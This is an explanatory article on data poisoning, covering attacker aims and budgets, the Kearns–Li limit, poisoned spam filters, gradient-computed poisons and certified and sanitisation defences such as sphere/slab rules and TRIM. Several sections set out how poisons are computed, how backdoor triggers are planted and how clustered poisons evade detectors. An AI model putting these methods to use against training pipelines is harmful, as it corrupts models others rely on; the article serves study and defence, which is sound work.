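# Data poisoning of training sets, and defences by hash-split ensembles and projection

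## What data poisoning is and how it is measured

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training examples so that a machine-learning model learns something its builders did not intend. Each such example is called a poison. Models are vulnerable because a program derives their rules from data, and much of that data comes from strangers. Microsoft designed its chatbot Tay to learn language from the people who chatted with it, and it learned offensive statements from them. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) count Tay among the poisonings that have happened in practice. They also include a case in which a group of extremists tried to corrupt Google's image search by submitting pictures of portable ovens on wheels, tagged as baby strollers for Jews.

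Defenders can try to find the poisons and remove them before training, which is called sanitisation. If they can't find them, they can still limit how much harm any one example does. One family of defences does this by splitting the training set by a fixed rule, training a separate model on each part and combining their predictions by vote. A second family confines examples, or training steps, to an allowed range.

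### How a model learns from examples

A training set is a collection of examples. In classification, the case researchers have studied most, each example pairs an input (such as a photograph of a road sign) with a label, the answer the model should give. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The loss measures how far the model's answer on an example is from the label, and training means changing the parameters until the average loss over the training set is low.

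Neural networks get there by gradient steps. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, and each slope gives the change in the loss if that parameter goes up a little. A gradient step moves all parameters a short way downhill. For n examples, parameters θ and a step size η,

θ(new) = θ(old) − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i. Every example in the training set has a place in that sum, whoever supplied it, and the formula puts no ceiling on the size of any gᵢ. An example that the model already gets right with ease adds almost nothing, while one that it gets badly wrong pulls hard. In practice each step uses a small batch of examples and starts where the previous step ended, so an example also affects the steps in which it takes no part.

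### What the attacker wants

Suppose the model reads road signs. An indiscriminate attack lowers its overall accuracy, so it makes more errors such as mistaking stop signs for speed limits. A targeted attack makes it misread one or a few stop signs that the attacker picked in advance, without changing how it reads other signs. A backdoor attack makes it misread any sign that carries a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger, which could be a small sticker. The model still reads signs without the trigger correctly.

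Papers use these terms differently. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) lists the same three aims, but *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists only two: attacks on availability, which make a model less useful overall, and attacks on integrity, which plant specific behaviour. In the title of *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), "targeted" means that the attacker chooses the label that triggered inputs receive, not the inputs themselves.

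How easily an attack can be detected depends heavily on its aim. Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tested an indiscriminate attack and a backdoor on three simple classifiers. They used 8,000 training images from each of two benchmarks, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of them. The indiscriminate attack gave randomly chosen images a random wrong label. At 20% poisoning, it reduced the accuracy of logistic regression, a linear model, on the digits from 90.05% to 83.0%, which anyone monitoring accuracy would notice. The backdoor attack stamped a white square of 3 by 3 pixels into a corner of the chosen images and relabelled them as class 0. They then added the square to test images from other classes and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of these images that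 the model assigned to class 0. It was between 96.67% and 100% in every setting, while accuracy on clean digits changed by at most 1.15 percentage points.

The random forest, a vote among 100 decision trees, resisted the wrong labels better than the other two classifiers, losing at most 0.75 points, but it learned the backdoor perfectly on the digits at all three rates. So a model's resistance to one of an attacker's aims is not evidence that it resists another. This is a small study with older kinds of model and a visible trigger, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to modern networks. But it does show why a good score on clean test data isn't evidence that a model is free of poisoning.

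### What the attacker can do and know

An attacker on a training set can insert an example, delete one, alter the input of an existing one, or flip a label, which means replacing the right label with a wrong one and leaving the input unchanged. Which of these the attacker can do depends on how the data reaches the trainer. Someone who posts pictures on a public website can insert examples but can't delete other people's, and can't control the labels if the trainer's own staff assign them. An attacker who can't control the labels needs clean-label poisons, which do harm through small changes to the input while their labels look correct to a human inspector. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, gives malware detection as a realistic case. Attackers can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus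 signatures or another outside process determines the labels.

Some attackers control the whole training procedure, which gives them far more power than this. An outside firm paid to train a customer's model can return one with almost any hidden behaviour, as long as the model does well on the customer's validation data. Vassilev and colleagues use the term model poisoning when the attacker controls the model's parameters. Defences that work on the training set don't help there, because the defender doesn't do the training.

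Cinà and colleagues distinguish three things an attacker may know: the clean training data, the model (including its parameters and training algorithm), and the test inputs on which the model is meant to fail. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, a black-box attacker knows next to nothing about it, and a grey-box attacker is anywhere in between. White-box attackers are rare in practice, but they are the right ones to test against because a defence that holds against full knowledge also holds against partial knowledge. Most black-box attackers in the poisoning literature know enough to collect similar data and train a surrogate model on it. They compute poisons against the surrogate and rely on them working on the real target too.

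The knowledge an attack needs seems to depend on its aim. The 2017 backdoor paper assumes an attacker who knows neither the model's architecture nor any training data beyond the poisons, and who tries to plant a backdoor with between 5 and 50 of them. Lowering a deep network's overall accuracy is harder. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) reports that existing attacks of that kind were weak and often failed when the attacker knew the model and the training data but not the test data.

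Poisoning changes a model's parameters, and everybody who uses the model afterwards gets the changed parameters. An attack at the time of use manipulates only the input to the finished model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, describe the classic version, in which an attacker with no access to the training data changes an image too slightly for a person to see and the model gives a wrong answer. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a backdoor, unlike indiscriminate or targeted poisoning, requires the attacker to put a trigger into the training data and later into the input as well. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* classifies attacks differently, grouping poisoning with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to break its safety rules, although a jailbreak leaves the training data untouched.

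### Counting the changes

The attacker's budget is the number of training examples the attacker may insert, delete or alter, or that number as a share of the training set. Both conventions are common, and they can give very different impressions of the same attack. Fifty poisoned examples are 1% of a training set of 5,000 but 0.0001% of a set of 50 million. Khan and Abusager's lowest setting is 5%, which sounds modest and amounts to 400 images. Cinà and colleagues, whose survey mostly covers image classifiers, count anything up to 10% of the training set as a small amount of poisoning, but poisoning 10% of a web-scale training set would be an enormous operation.

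The number of poisons is a suitable measure when an attacker must spend money or effort on each one, while their share of the training set suits an attacker who controls a fixed part of the sources, because the number of poisons then grows with the data. Experiments must determine whether an attack's success depends on the number or the share, and the answer may differ with the attacker's aim. The share also depends on whether it is calculated from the training set before or after the poisons are added. For example, 100 poisons added to 900 clean examples are 10% of the new training set but 11.1% of the old one.

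For proofs, researchers need a measure that covers insertions, deletions and alterations at once. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, use the symmetric difference. For a clean training set T and a poisoned one U it consists of everything that is in one set and not in the other:

T ⊖ U = (T \ U) ∪ (U \ T)

Here T \ U means the examples in T that are missing from U, and the size of the attack is the number of elements in the symmetric difference T ⊖ U. If T is {a, b, c} and the attacker inserts d, the symmetric difference is {d}. If the attacker instead deletes c, the symmetric difference is {c}. Both attacks have size 1. Altering c into c′ has size 2, because it counts as a deletion plus an insertion and the symmetric difference is {c, c′}. Flipping a label also has size 2, because the label is part of the example.

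Altering an image counts as one deletion plus one insertion, which halves some headline figures when the attacker alters images. Levine and Feizi's defence can guarantee its answers on at least half of the test images in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs, against nine insertions or deletions, but only four alterations. Work on label flips alone usually counts the flips themselves, so a guarantee against 300 flips can't be compared directly with a guarantee against 300 insertions.

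### Two ways to limit a poison

If an attacker adds the value 1,000 to a set of 99 numbers that lie between −1 and 1 and average 0, the mean rises from 0 to 10. The mean is a trained model with a single parameter, θ, chosen to minimise the average of (θ − x)². At θ = 0, the poisoned value contributes a gradient of size 2,000, while each original value contributes at most 2.

Projection replaces a point with the nearest point in an allowed set. If the allowed set is the range from −1 to 1, projection leaves the honest numbers unchanged and turns 1,000 into 1, so the mean is 0.01. No other poison value would have moved the mean further. The defender doesn't need to identify the poison. Changing an honest −1 to 1 in a set of a hundred would move the mean by 0.02, which is twice as far, but the symmetric difference counts this as two changes.

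Besides data, a defender can project gradients, parameters, or a network's internal representations of its inputs. Gradient clipping, for example, shrinks any gradient that exceeds a maximum length. Gradient descent that returns to the allowed set after every step is called projected gradient descent. In each case, someone has to choose the allowed set. Too narrow a range distorts honest values, while too wide a range leaves the attacker room. If the defender estimates the range from poisoned data, the attacker can influence it.

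The other defence splits the hundred numbers into ten groups of ten, takes the mean of each group and reports the median of the ten means. The poison raises the mean of its group to about 100. The other nine means still lie between −1 and 1, and the median falls among them no matter how large the poison is.

As the number of poisons grows, projection weakens gradually, while the median fails suddenly. With projection, five poisons of 1,000 each move the mean to 5/104, or about 0.05, and each further poison moves it slightly more. The median of the ten group means stays close to the honest means when four groups are corrupted. When a fifth is corrupted, the median falls halfway between an honest mean and a corrupted one, and it jumps above 40.

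An attacker with five poisons would therefore like to put them in five different groups or, better still, disrupt all ten groups with one poison. Disrupting them all is easy if the groups follow the order of a list, because an example inserted at the top pushes every later example down one place, and some of them into the next group. Defenders instead assign groups with a hash function, a fixed rule that computes a number from the example alone. Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values of an image, divide by the number of groups and use the remainder to pick the group. Inserting, deleting or reordering other examples can't change where a given example goes, so one insertion or deletion changes only one group. The rule does not have to be secret, but an attacker who knows it can choose which group each poison enters, so the guarantee has to assume that this happens.

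A hash-split ensemble replaces the group means with models, called base models, and the median with a vote. Its protection comes from keeping the groups separate rather than from the vote itself. Levine and Feizi note that in older voting methods, each model is trained on its own random sample of the same training set, so a single poison can reach many models. But separation also leaves each base model with only a fraction of the data, and a neural network can lose accuracy as a result that voting cannot restore.

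Cinà and colleagues sort defences into six kinds: sanitising the training data, making the training robust, inspecting the finished model, cleaning it, reconstructing the trigger, and filtering inputs when the model is used. Hash-split ensembles and most uses of projection are forms of robust training and leave the poisoned examples in the training set.

### How to judge a defence

The easiest test runs known attacks against the defence and reports the attack success rate. A low rate shows that those attacks fail with the budgets tested, but it is weak evidence about other attacks. Vassilev and colleagues describe two sanitisation methods, spectral signatures and activation clustering, which look for poisons that stand apart in a network's internal representations. Both had some success with image classifiers but were ineffective against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers.

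A harder test uses an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the poisons to defeat it. If the attacker succeeds, the defence fails at that budget. If not, the defence may be sound or the attacker may not have been clever enough, and the experiment can't show which. The best-known argument for such tests comes from attacks made when a model is in use. Vassilev and colleagues report that one team used tailored attacks to get around 13 published defences of this kind.

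A certificate is a proven number of poisons that cannot change the prediction on a given input, whatever those poisons look like. For a hash-split ensemble, the number follows from the margin of the vote. The certificate is useful because the proof works even when the defender has only the poisoned data. It covers every training set within the stated distance of that data, including the clean set if the attacker kept to the budget. In that case, the defender knows that the clean data would have given the same prediction.

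A certificate guarantees only that poisons did not change the prediction, which may still be wrong. Papers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose certificate is at least the stated budget. A certificate also applies to one exact input, so the same picture with a trigger added needs its own. It does not cover attackers outside the threat model, such as one who controls the training code.

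A certificate gives a lower bound on the number of poisons a defence can withstand on a given input, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. If the certificate is 9 and an adaptive attacker first breaks the defence with 200 poisons, the true limit lies somewhere in between. The gap can be wide because the proof, the attack or both are loose.

Levine and Feizi contrast their certificates with an older kind of guarantee, on average accuracy. The 2017 "certified defense" of Steinhardt and colleagues bounds overall performance, assuming that the test data and the clean training data come from the same distribution. Such a bound is appropriate for indiscriminate attacks but much less informative about targeted ones. An attacker who flips the answer on a single input out of 10,000 lowers average accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, so the guarantee can still hold.

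## From malicious errors to computed poisons, 1985 to 2017

### A limit on learning from malicious examples

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a mathematical model of learning. A learner receives examples drawn at random from an unknown distribution and must, with high probability, find a rule whose error on further examples is below a target e. A year later Valiant added malicious errors to the model. An adversary now picks each example with probability b, and otherwise the example is drawn at random as before. The adversary knows the correct rule, the distribution and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power.

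Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that no learner can guarantee an error below e unless

b < e / (1 + e)

For e = 0.1 this is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. Their proof needs only two candidate rules that the adversary can make indistinguishable. Suppose a spam filter must choose between rules A and B. Both rules label pill adverts as spam and personal letters as legitimate. Rule A labels loan offers as spam and newsletters as legitimate, while rule B swaps those two labels.

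Suppose that if A is correct, the honest spam is 90% pill adverts and 10% loan offers. The adversary adds newsletters labelled as spam, one for every ten honest examples. Eleven messages labelled as spam then contain, on average, nine pill adverts, one loan offer and one newsletter. If B is correct, suppose the honest spam is 90% pill adverts and 10% newsletters. The adversary adds loan offers instead, and the mixture is the same. The adversary does the same with the legitimate mail. The filter can only guess between A and B, and a wrong guess misclassifies 10% of the honest spam, so it misses the target. In general, the two mixtures match when the adversary's share b equals the honest share (1 − b) × e of the disputed kind of message, which gives b = e/(1 + e). An adversary with a larger share can supply honest examples some of the time.

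More data doesn't help, because the two mixtures are identical. Just below the limit, learning is possible but takes many examples. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, a learner needs at least on the order of e/Δ² examples when the malicious share is Δ below the limit. With e = 0.1, that is about 1,000 examples for a gap of one percentage point and 100,000 for a gap of a tenth of a point.

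Kearns and Li also proved that if b is below e/4, a learner with enough examples can reach the target by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them, although finding that rule may take impractically long. So for a target of 10%, a learner can in principle tolerate a malicious share of 2%, but not 10%.

Random errors are much easier to handle than malicious ones. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), which still uses Valiant's model, contrasts malicious noise with benign noise, where each label is independently wrong with the same probability. For some families of rules, efficient algorithms can tolerate any such probability below one half.

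The limit describes the worst-case data distribution as well as the worst-case adversary. In the example, the honest mail had to contain just the right amount of the disputed messages, and an attacker may do less damage with real data. But without assumptions about the data, no learning algorithm can guarantee 99% accuracy against an attacker who supplies 1% of the examples.

### Poisoned spam filters

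Spam filters were an early practical target because they learn from mail that strangers send. John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the filter POPFile, presented his tests at a conference at MIT in 2004. Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004) quotes a BBC account of them. He sent himself the same message 10,000 times, adding random words each time. He then used the messages that got through to train a second, "evil" filter, which helped him find the best words to add. With random words alone, only 0.04% of the padded messages reached the inbox.

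The words that did work included "Berkshire" and "Marriott". *spam classification breaker*, a mailing-list post from February 2004, guesses that Graham-Cumming had attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at a Marriott. Such words are personal, so a spammer would have to repeat the search for every victim. People called this "Bayesian poisoning", but by the definitions used here it is mostly an attack at the time of use, since the spammer looks for weaknesses in a filter that has already been trained.

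Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked the learning itself. Their target was SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads. It gives each word a score based on s, the share of spam that contains the word, and h, the share of legitimate mail that contains it:

score = s / (s + h)

The filter corrects the scores of words with little evidence, then combines the most informative scores to classify a message as spam, legitimate or unsure. The attacker sends spam containing many words that occur in legitimate mail. The victim correctly labels it as spam, and training on it makes the filter treat those words as evidence of spam.

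In a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, a word that appears in ten legitimate messages and no spam has an uncorrected score of 0. Adding 100 attack emails that contain the word to the spam raises s to 100/5,100 and leaves h at 10/5,000, so the score rises to 0.91. For a common word that starts in 1,000 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages, the score rises only from 0.05 to 0.13. The attack therefore works best on rarer words, and an email can contain a very large number of them.

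Nelson and colleagues put 90,000 words from Usenet, a network of discussion groups, into each attack email. When the attacker controlled 1% of a training set of about 10,000 messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% figure somewhat understates the size of the attack, though. At 2% of the messages, the attack emails contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail together, so the attack would have looked very large to a defender who counted words instead of messages.

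They also tried a targeted attack, meant to stop one email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, from reaching its reader. The attacker guesses some of the words in that email and sends spam containing them. With 300 attack emails and 30% of the words guessed correctly, the attack changed how the filter classified 60% of the target emails.

Their main defence, Reject On Negative Impact, was a form of sanitisation. It trains a small filter on 20 messages, with and without the suspect email, and compares the errors on 50 others. It repeats this five times and discards the email if the average damage is large. In a preliminary experiment, this caught every dictionary email and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the targeted attack, whose damage falls on a future email that isn't among the 50. Later attackers designed their poisons more deliberately to evade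 sanitisation.

Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González (2019), in *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, adapted the idea to models that learn continuously. Their rule skips any example whose label the current model scores below 0.1. It cancelled an attack that otherwise raised the confusion between handwritten 6s and 9s from 12% to 25%, but that attack wasn't designed to evade the rule.

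### Poisons computed by gradient ascent

Stuffing emails with a dictionary works because word scores are simple enough to reason about by hand. For other models, an attacker needs a way to compute the poison. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) gave one for support vector machines, which were then popular classifiers. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible, and only the training examples at the margin's edge or on the wrong side of it determine the boundary.

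The attacker's problem has two levels. Let T be the clean training set, V a separate validation set that the attacker holds, and (x, y) a poison with input x and a fixed label y:

choose x to maximise loss(V, θ*)

where θ* is the θ that minimises loss(T ∪ {(x, y)}, θ)

The victim solves the lower problem by training as usual. The attacker solves the upper one, and every candidate x changes the solution to the lower problem. There are too many possible images to try them all, so the attacker needs the slope of the validation loss, which is how much the loss changes when the poison changes slightly. By the chain rule, this slope depends on how the trained parameters respond to the poison. In the earlier example of a mean of 100 numbers, raising one number by 1 raises the mean by 0.01. A support vector machine has no such simple formula, but its best solution satisfies a known set of equations.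 Biggio and colleagues differentiate these equations to find how the solution shifts.

To make the poison, the attacker copies a real example and flips its label. The attacker then trains the model, computes the slope, moves the poison a short way uphill, and repeats these steps until the validation loss stops rising. Each move must be tiny because the equations hold only while the same examples determine the boundary.

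Without a constraint, the search may push the poison to absurd values. With a linear boundary, the validation loss can keep growing as the poison gets further away, just as a larger outlier always moves a mean further. Biggio and colleagues kept the poison inside a box in one experiment, and their general procedure stops the search when the poison gets too far from the training data. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) write the restriction as an explicit projection into the allowed range of inputs after each step, and describe this as the standard approach of earlier attacks. In poisoning research, then, attackers used projected gradients before defenders did.

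Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on three pairs of handwritten digits (7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0), with 100 images in each training set. In the runs they show, a single poisoned image raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Flipping an image's label without changing the image did much less harm. The computed changes made the poisoned image look more like the digit named by its false label. For example, the lower part of a 7 straightened to resemble a 1.

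A single poison among a hundred training points is already about 1% of the data, and results varied widely between random training sets. The attacker also knew the whole training set and chose the poison's label. Biggio and colleagues consider control of labels an important practical limitation. But some services do take labels from strangers, and Muñoz-González and colleagues cite PDFRate, an online malware detector that lets users confirm or dispute its verdicts.

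### Two early defences

Defenders had begun to borrow from robust statistics before the 2012 attack. Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) designed ANTIDOTE to protect detectors that look for anomalies in network traffic. These detectors used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. They treated traffic that fit those directions as normal and whatever was left over as suspicious. An attacker could add traffic that increased the variation in a chosen direction, so that the detector would later accept an attack in that direction as normal.

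ANTIDOTE replaced the standard method with a robust version, which uses a measure of spread that a few extreme values can't inflate. In the earlier example of 99 numbers between −1 and 1, adding the value 1,000 raises the variance from at most 1 to about 9,900 but hardly changes the median distance from the median.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011) proposed bagging as a defence. In this older voting method, each model learns from its own random sample of the training set. They hoped that poisons would act like outliers and that averaging over many samples would dilute them. But in standard bagging each sample is as large as the original set, with repeats allowed, so a given poison lands in about 63% of the samples. They did not prove that the vote would withstand poisoning, and certified versions of bagging did not appear until the 2020s.

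### Computed poisons for neural networks

The 2012 method is not easily applied to neural networks. Solving its equations directly requires a matrix with one row and one column per parameter, or about 200 billion entries for a network with 450,000 parameters. The equations also hold only at the exact optimum, and people usually stop training a network before it reaches that point.

Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided both problems by treating training as a fixed number of gradient steps instead of a finished optimisation. Their attack trains the model for a set number of steps, such as 60 or 200, then goes back through them in reverse, adding up the poison's influence on each one. It recomputes the earlier parameters on the way back, so it doesn't have to store them all. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of steps.

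This worked well on small models. They trained spam classifiers on 100 emails and added up to 20 poisons. When the attacker controlled about 15% of the training data, the error of two linear classifiers rose to as much as 30%, and that of a neural network with ten hidden neurons to as much as 25%. They also poisoned a linear classifier of all ten digits to make it misread 8s as 3s. With less than 4% of the training data poisoned, its error on 8s rose from about 20% to 50%, while its error on the other digits was largely unaffected.

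The deep network was a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, with more than 450,000 parameters, and was trained to distinguish the digits 1, 5 and 6. Ten poisons among 1,000 training images increased its error only slightly, and not significantly. The same amount of poison raised a linear classifier's error from 2% to 4.3%, so the small number of poisons can't fully explain why the network's error rose so little.

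Muñoz-González and colleagues suggest that deep networks may be more resilient, but they present the experiment as a proof of concept, with one network and five random splits of the data. It can't show whether the network resisted poisoning or the search got stuck on weak poisons. Computing the poisons against the linear classifier took less computation, but they failed completely when reused against the convolutional network.

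## Keeping training points inside an allowed region, from 2017

Until 2017, researchers had mostly tested sanitisation against known attacks, so they couldn't rule out that a cleverer attack would get through. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) tried to limit the damage from all possible attacks. Their defender defines an allowed region of the input space, discards every training example outside it and trains on the rest. Their attacker knows the region, the training method and the clean data, and can add poisoned examples but can't change existing ones.

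### The sphere and the slab

Both of their rules start from the centre of each class, which is the average of its inputs. Take an example with input x and label y, and let μ be the centre of class y and ν the centre of the other class. The sphere rule limits the distance from the example to its own class centre:

‖x − μ‖ ≤ r

The slab rule limits only the part of that distance that runs along the line joining the two centres:

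|(x − μ) · (μ − ν)| ≤ s

Suppose the two classes have centres at (0, 0) and (4, 0). Examples of the first class must lie within 3 of their centre (the sphere rule) and within 1 of it measured along the line joining the two centres (the slab rule). An example at (2, 0) breaks only the slab rule, because it is 2 from its centre along that line. An example at (0, 5) breaks only the sphere rule, and one at (0, 2) satisfies both.

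The slab is useful because a sphere becomes a weak restriction when inputs have many features. If 10,000 features each vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, honest examples lie about 100 from their centre. A sphere large enough to include them also includes a poisoned point that is 100 away in a single direction, even though honest examples rarely lie more than 3 from the centre in any given direction. The slab rule excludes such points only in the direction that separates the classes.

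Steinhardt and colleagues discard examples that break a rule, but a defender could instead project them onto the allowed region. In the earlier example of 99 numbers, discarding the value 1,000 leaves the mean at 0, while projecting it to 1 raises the mean to 0.01. But an attacker who knows the rule will submit 1, which makes the mean 0.01 under either defence. The choice matters more for honest outliers, which discarding removes and projection distorts.

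### A bound on every attack inside the region

Call the average loss on the clean training data the clean loss, and let ε be the number of poisons divided by the number of clean examples. For any model θ, define

U(θ) = clean loss of θ + ε × (highest loss of θ on any allowed point)

Whatever poisons the attacker chooses, U(θ) limits the damage, by a short argument:

1. The clean loss of the trained model is at most its clean loss plus its loss on the poisons, because losses are never negative.
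2. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so this total is no higher than the total for any other model θ.
3. No allowed poison can cost θ more than the highest loss on any allowed point, so the total for θ is at most U(θ).

The argument works for every θ, including models that nobody would use. To get the tightest bound, the defender therefore looks for the θ that minimises U(θ).

The bound is loose unless the trained model fits the poisons well. Suppose the clean numbers lie between −1 and 1 with mean 0 and variance v, the allowed range is −1 to 1, and there is one poison for every ten clean numbers. The loss is the squared distance from θ. U is lowest at θ = 0, where the clean loss is v and the highest loss on an allowed point is 1, so U(0) = v + 0.1. The most harmful attack sets every poison to 1, which moves the mean to 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, and raises the clean loss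 by only about 0.008. Most of the 0.1 is loss on the poisons, which the defender doesn't care about.

Steinhardt and colleagues minimise U by alternating between the roles of attacker and defender, with one round for each poisoned point. In each round, they find the allowed point with the highest loss under the current model, record U, and take a gradient step that lowers the clean loss plus ε times the loss on that point. The lowest recorded U is the bound, and the points they found form a candidate attack.

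This attack can be used to check how tight the bound is. If a model trained on the clean data and the candidate attack has a total loss close to the lowest U, the bound can hardly be improved. For convex losses, which have no local minima for training to get stuck in, Steinhardt and colleagues prove that the gap between this loss and the bound shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows.

The bound on test loss assumes that the loss on clean training data is close to the loss on new data, which requires enough examples and a model that doesn't overfit. It also assumes that discarding outliers from the clean data hardly changes the model. The proof requires a convex loss, which excludes neural networks. An attacker might steer a network's training into a bad local minimum, and then step 2 fails because training no longer finds the lowest total loss. Computing the bound also requires clean data,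 which a defender under attack doesn't have. Steinhardt and colleagues intend it for assessing a defence at the design stage, on datasets known to be clean.

### Digits, dogs and film reviews

The first experiments tested the sphere and slab rules together on support vector machines, with an "oracle" defender who knew the true class centres. One dataset had 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7. The other had 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, each represented by 2,048 features from a neural network. With 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, none of the attacks tried raised the test error above 4% on either dataset. The certified upper bounds on test error were 7% for the digits and 10% for the dogs and fish.

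A rule that is close to sufficient on one dataset can be nearly useless on another. The IMDB film reviews, which the model had to classify as positive or negative, were much easier to poison. Adding 750 poisoned reviews to a set of 25,000 (3%) raised the test error from 12% to 23%, even though every poisoned review had to get past the oracle. Each review is a list of counts for 89,527 different words, most of which are irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film. Steinhardt and colleagues think the irrelevant words enlarge the allowed region without moving the two classes further apart.

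A real defender has to estimate the centres from data that may include poisons. When Steinhardt and colleagues gave their defender only centres averaged from the poisoned data, an attack with 30% poisons raised the error on the digits from 1% to 40%, and on dogs and fish from 1% to 22%. The attack on the digits put nearly all of its poisons in one place. This shifted the centre of their class, which turned the line between the two centres and the slab with it. Points far outside the original slab were then inside the new one.

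How far a centre moves depends strongly on the number of poisons. If the two classes are equally large and all the poisons go into one of them, a 30% budget makes up 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%, of that class and moves its centre 37.5% of the way towards the poisons. A 3% budget moves it less than 6% of the way. Steinhardt and colleagues could therefore still certify both image datasets for budgets up to 5%, even with centres computed from poisoned data.

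### Attacks built to pass the detectors

The next paper from the same three researchers took the attacker's side. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five detectors, all of which they fitted to the mixture of clean and poisoned data:

- The sphere rule.
- The slab rule.
- A loss detector, which trains a model on all the data and discards the examples that it fits worst.
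- A nearest-neighbour detector, which discards examples that are far from their fifth-nearest neighbour.
- A detector based on singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in which the data vary and discards examples that lie mostly outside them.

Each detector removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. These defences defeated all the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tried, none of which had been designed to evade them.

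The new attacks place their poisons close together. In the Enron spam dataset, which has 4,137 training emails, a 3% budget allows 124 poisoned emails. If these are nearly identical, each has more than a hundred close neighbours, so the nearest-neighbour detector passes it however far the cluster is from legitimate mail. A cluster also changes what the other fitted detectors count as normal. Enough poisons in one direction make it one of the main directions of the data. Fitting 124 copies of a strange example also reduces the total training loss far more than fitting one, so the model tends to fit the copies well and the loss detector passes them.

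Clustering the poisons barely weakens the attack. Koh and colleagues proved that for support vector machines and logistic regression with two classes, two distinct poisons, one in each class, can produce any model that a larger variety of poisons could. The proof assumes a fixed allowed region that is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Deleting duplicates doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can add a little noise to each copy.

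The sphere and slab rules are harder to evade this way, because 3% poisoned data barely moves a class centre. Against these rules, the attacker searches only among points that satisfy them. The influence attack, one of the three attacks, uses projected gradient ascent like the attacks of 2012 and 2017, but it projects points onto the region the defender allows.

The other two attacks are faster because they first choose a bad model for the defender to learn. The attacker takes test examples that the clean model gets wrong or nearly wrong, flips their labels, adds copies of them to the clean data and trains a "decoy" model on the combined set. The decoy makes many errors on test data but still fits the clean training data fairly well. The attacker then looks for allowed poisons that would make training end near the decoy. One method solves for poisons whose gradients cancel those of the clean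 data at the decoy, so that training stays there once it arrives. On two processor cores, this method found an attack with 17% error in 27 seconds, while the influence attack needed 286 minutes and a graphics processor.

The second method improves the candidate attack from the 2017 paper. The original search collects the points with the highest loss, including ones the model will never fit. In the example of the mean, it would alternate between 1 and −1, and those poisons would cancel out. The loss detector also catches high-loss points, and on Enron it held the original attack to 10% error. Requiring every poison to have a low loss under the decoy model solves both problems.

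With 3% poisoned data, the strongest attack raised test error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, against whichever of the five detectors worked best. The attacks were less effective on the two image datasets that the 2017 paper had certified, which is consistent with its proof that those datasets are hard to poison.

Poisoning 3% of the data can add 21 percentage points of error because training doesn't minimise the number of errors directly, which is computationally very hard. It minimises a substitute such as the hinge loss, which keeps growing the further an example is on the wrong side of the boundary. A few poisons with huge losses can then outweigh many clean examples with small ones, and the model misclassifies the clean examples. If training did minimise the number of errors, 3% poisons could add at most about 3 percentage points of error on the training data. Koh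 and colleagues also found that stronger regularisation, which penalises large parameters, can increase the damage, because the model becomes less able to fit both the poisons and the clean examples.

Koh and colleagues give their attacker considerable advantages, such as knowing the test examples. Without the test examples, the strongest attack on Enron reached 19.0% error instead of 23.7%. The loss detector considerably reduced the damage when the defender's loss function or training procedure differed from the one the attacker had planned for. The researchers tested only linear models and leave open whether the attacks work as well on neural networks.

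### The same contest in regression

Regression models predict a number instead of a class, and an attacker can give a poisoned training point any allowed number. In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues attacked linear regression, which fits a line (or its equivalent with many inputs) by minimising the average squared error. In a case study on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, their attack changed the model's doses for 75% of patients by an average of 93%.

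Their defence, TRIM, keeps the training points that lie closest to the fitted line. The defender has to supply the number of clean points, n. TRIM then works as follows:

1. Pick n points at random and fit a line to them.
2. Compute the error of every point in the training set, including those left out so far, and keep the n points with the smallest errors.
3. Fit a new line to these points, and return to step 2 until the error on the kept points stops falling.

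The allowed region is therefore a band around the line that moves with the line. Neither step can increase the error on the kept points, and there are only finitely many ways to choose n points, so the procedure must stop. But it may stop at a solution that isn't the best one.

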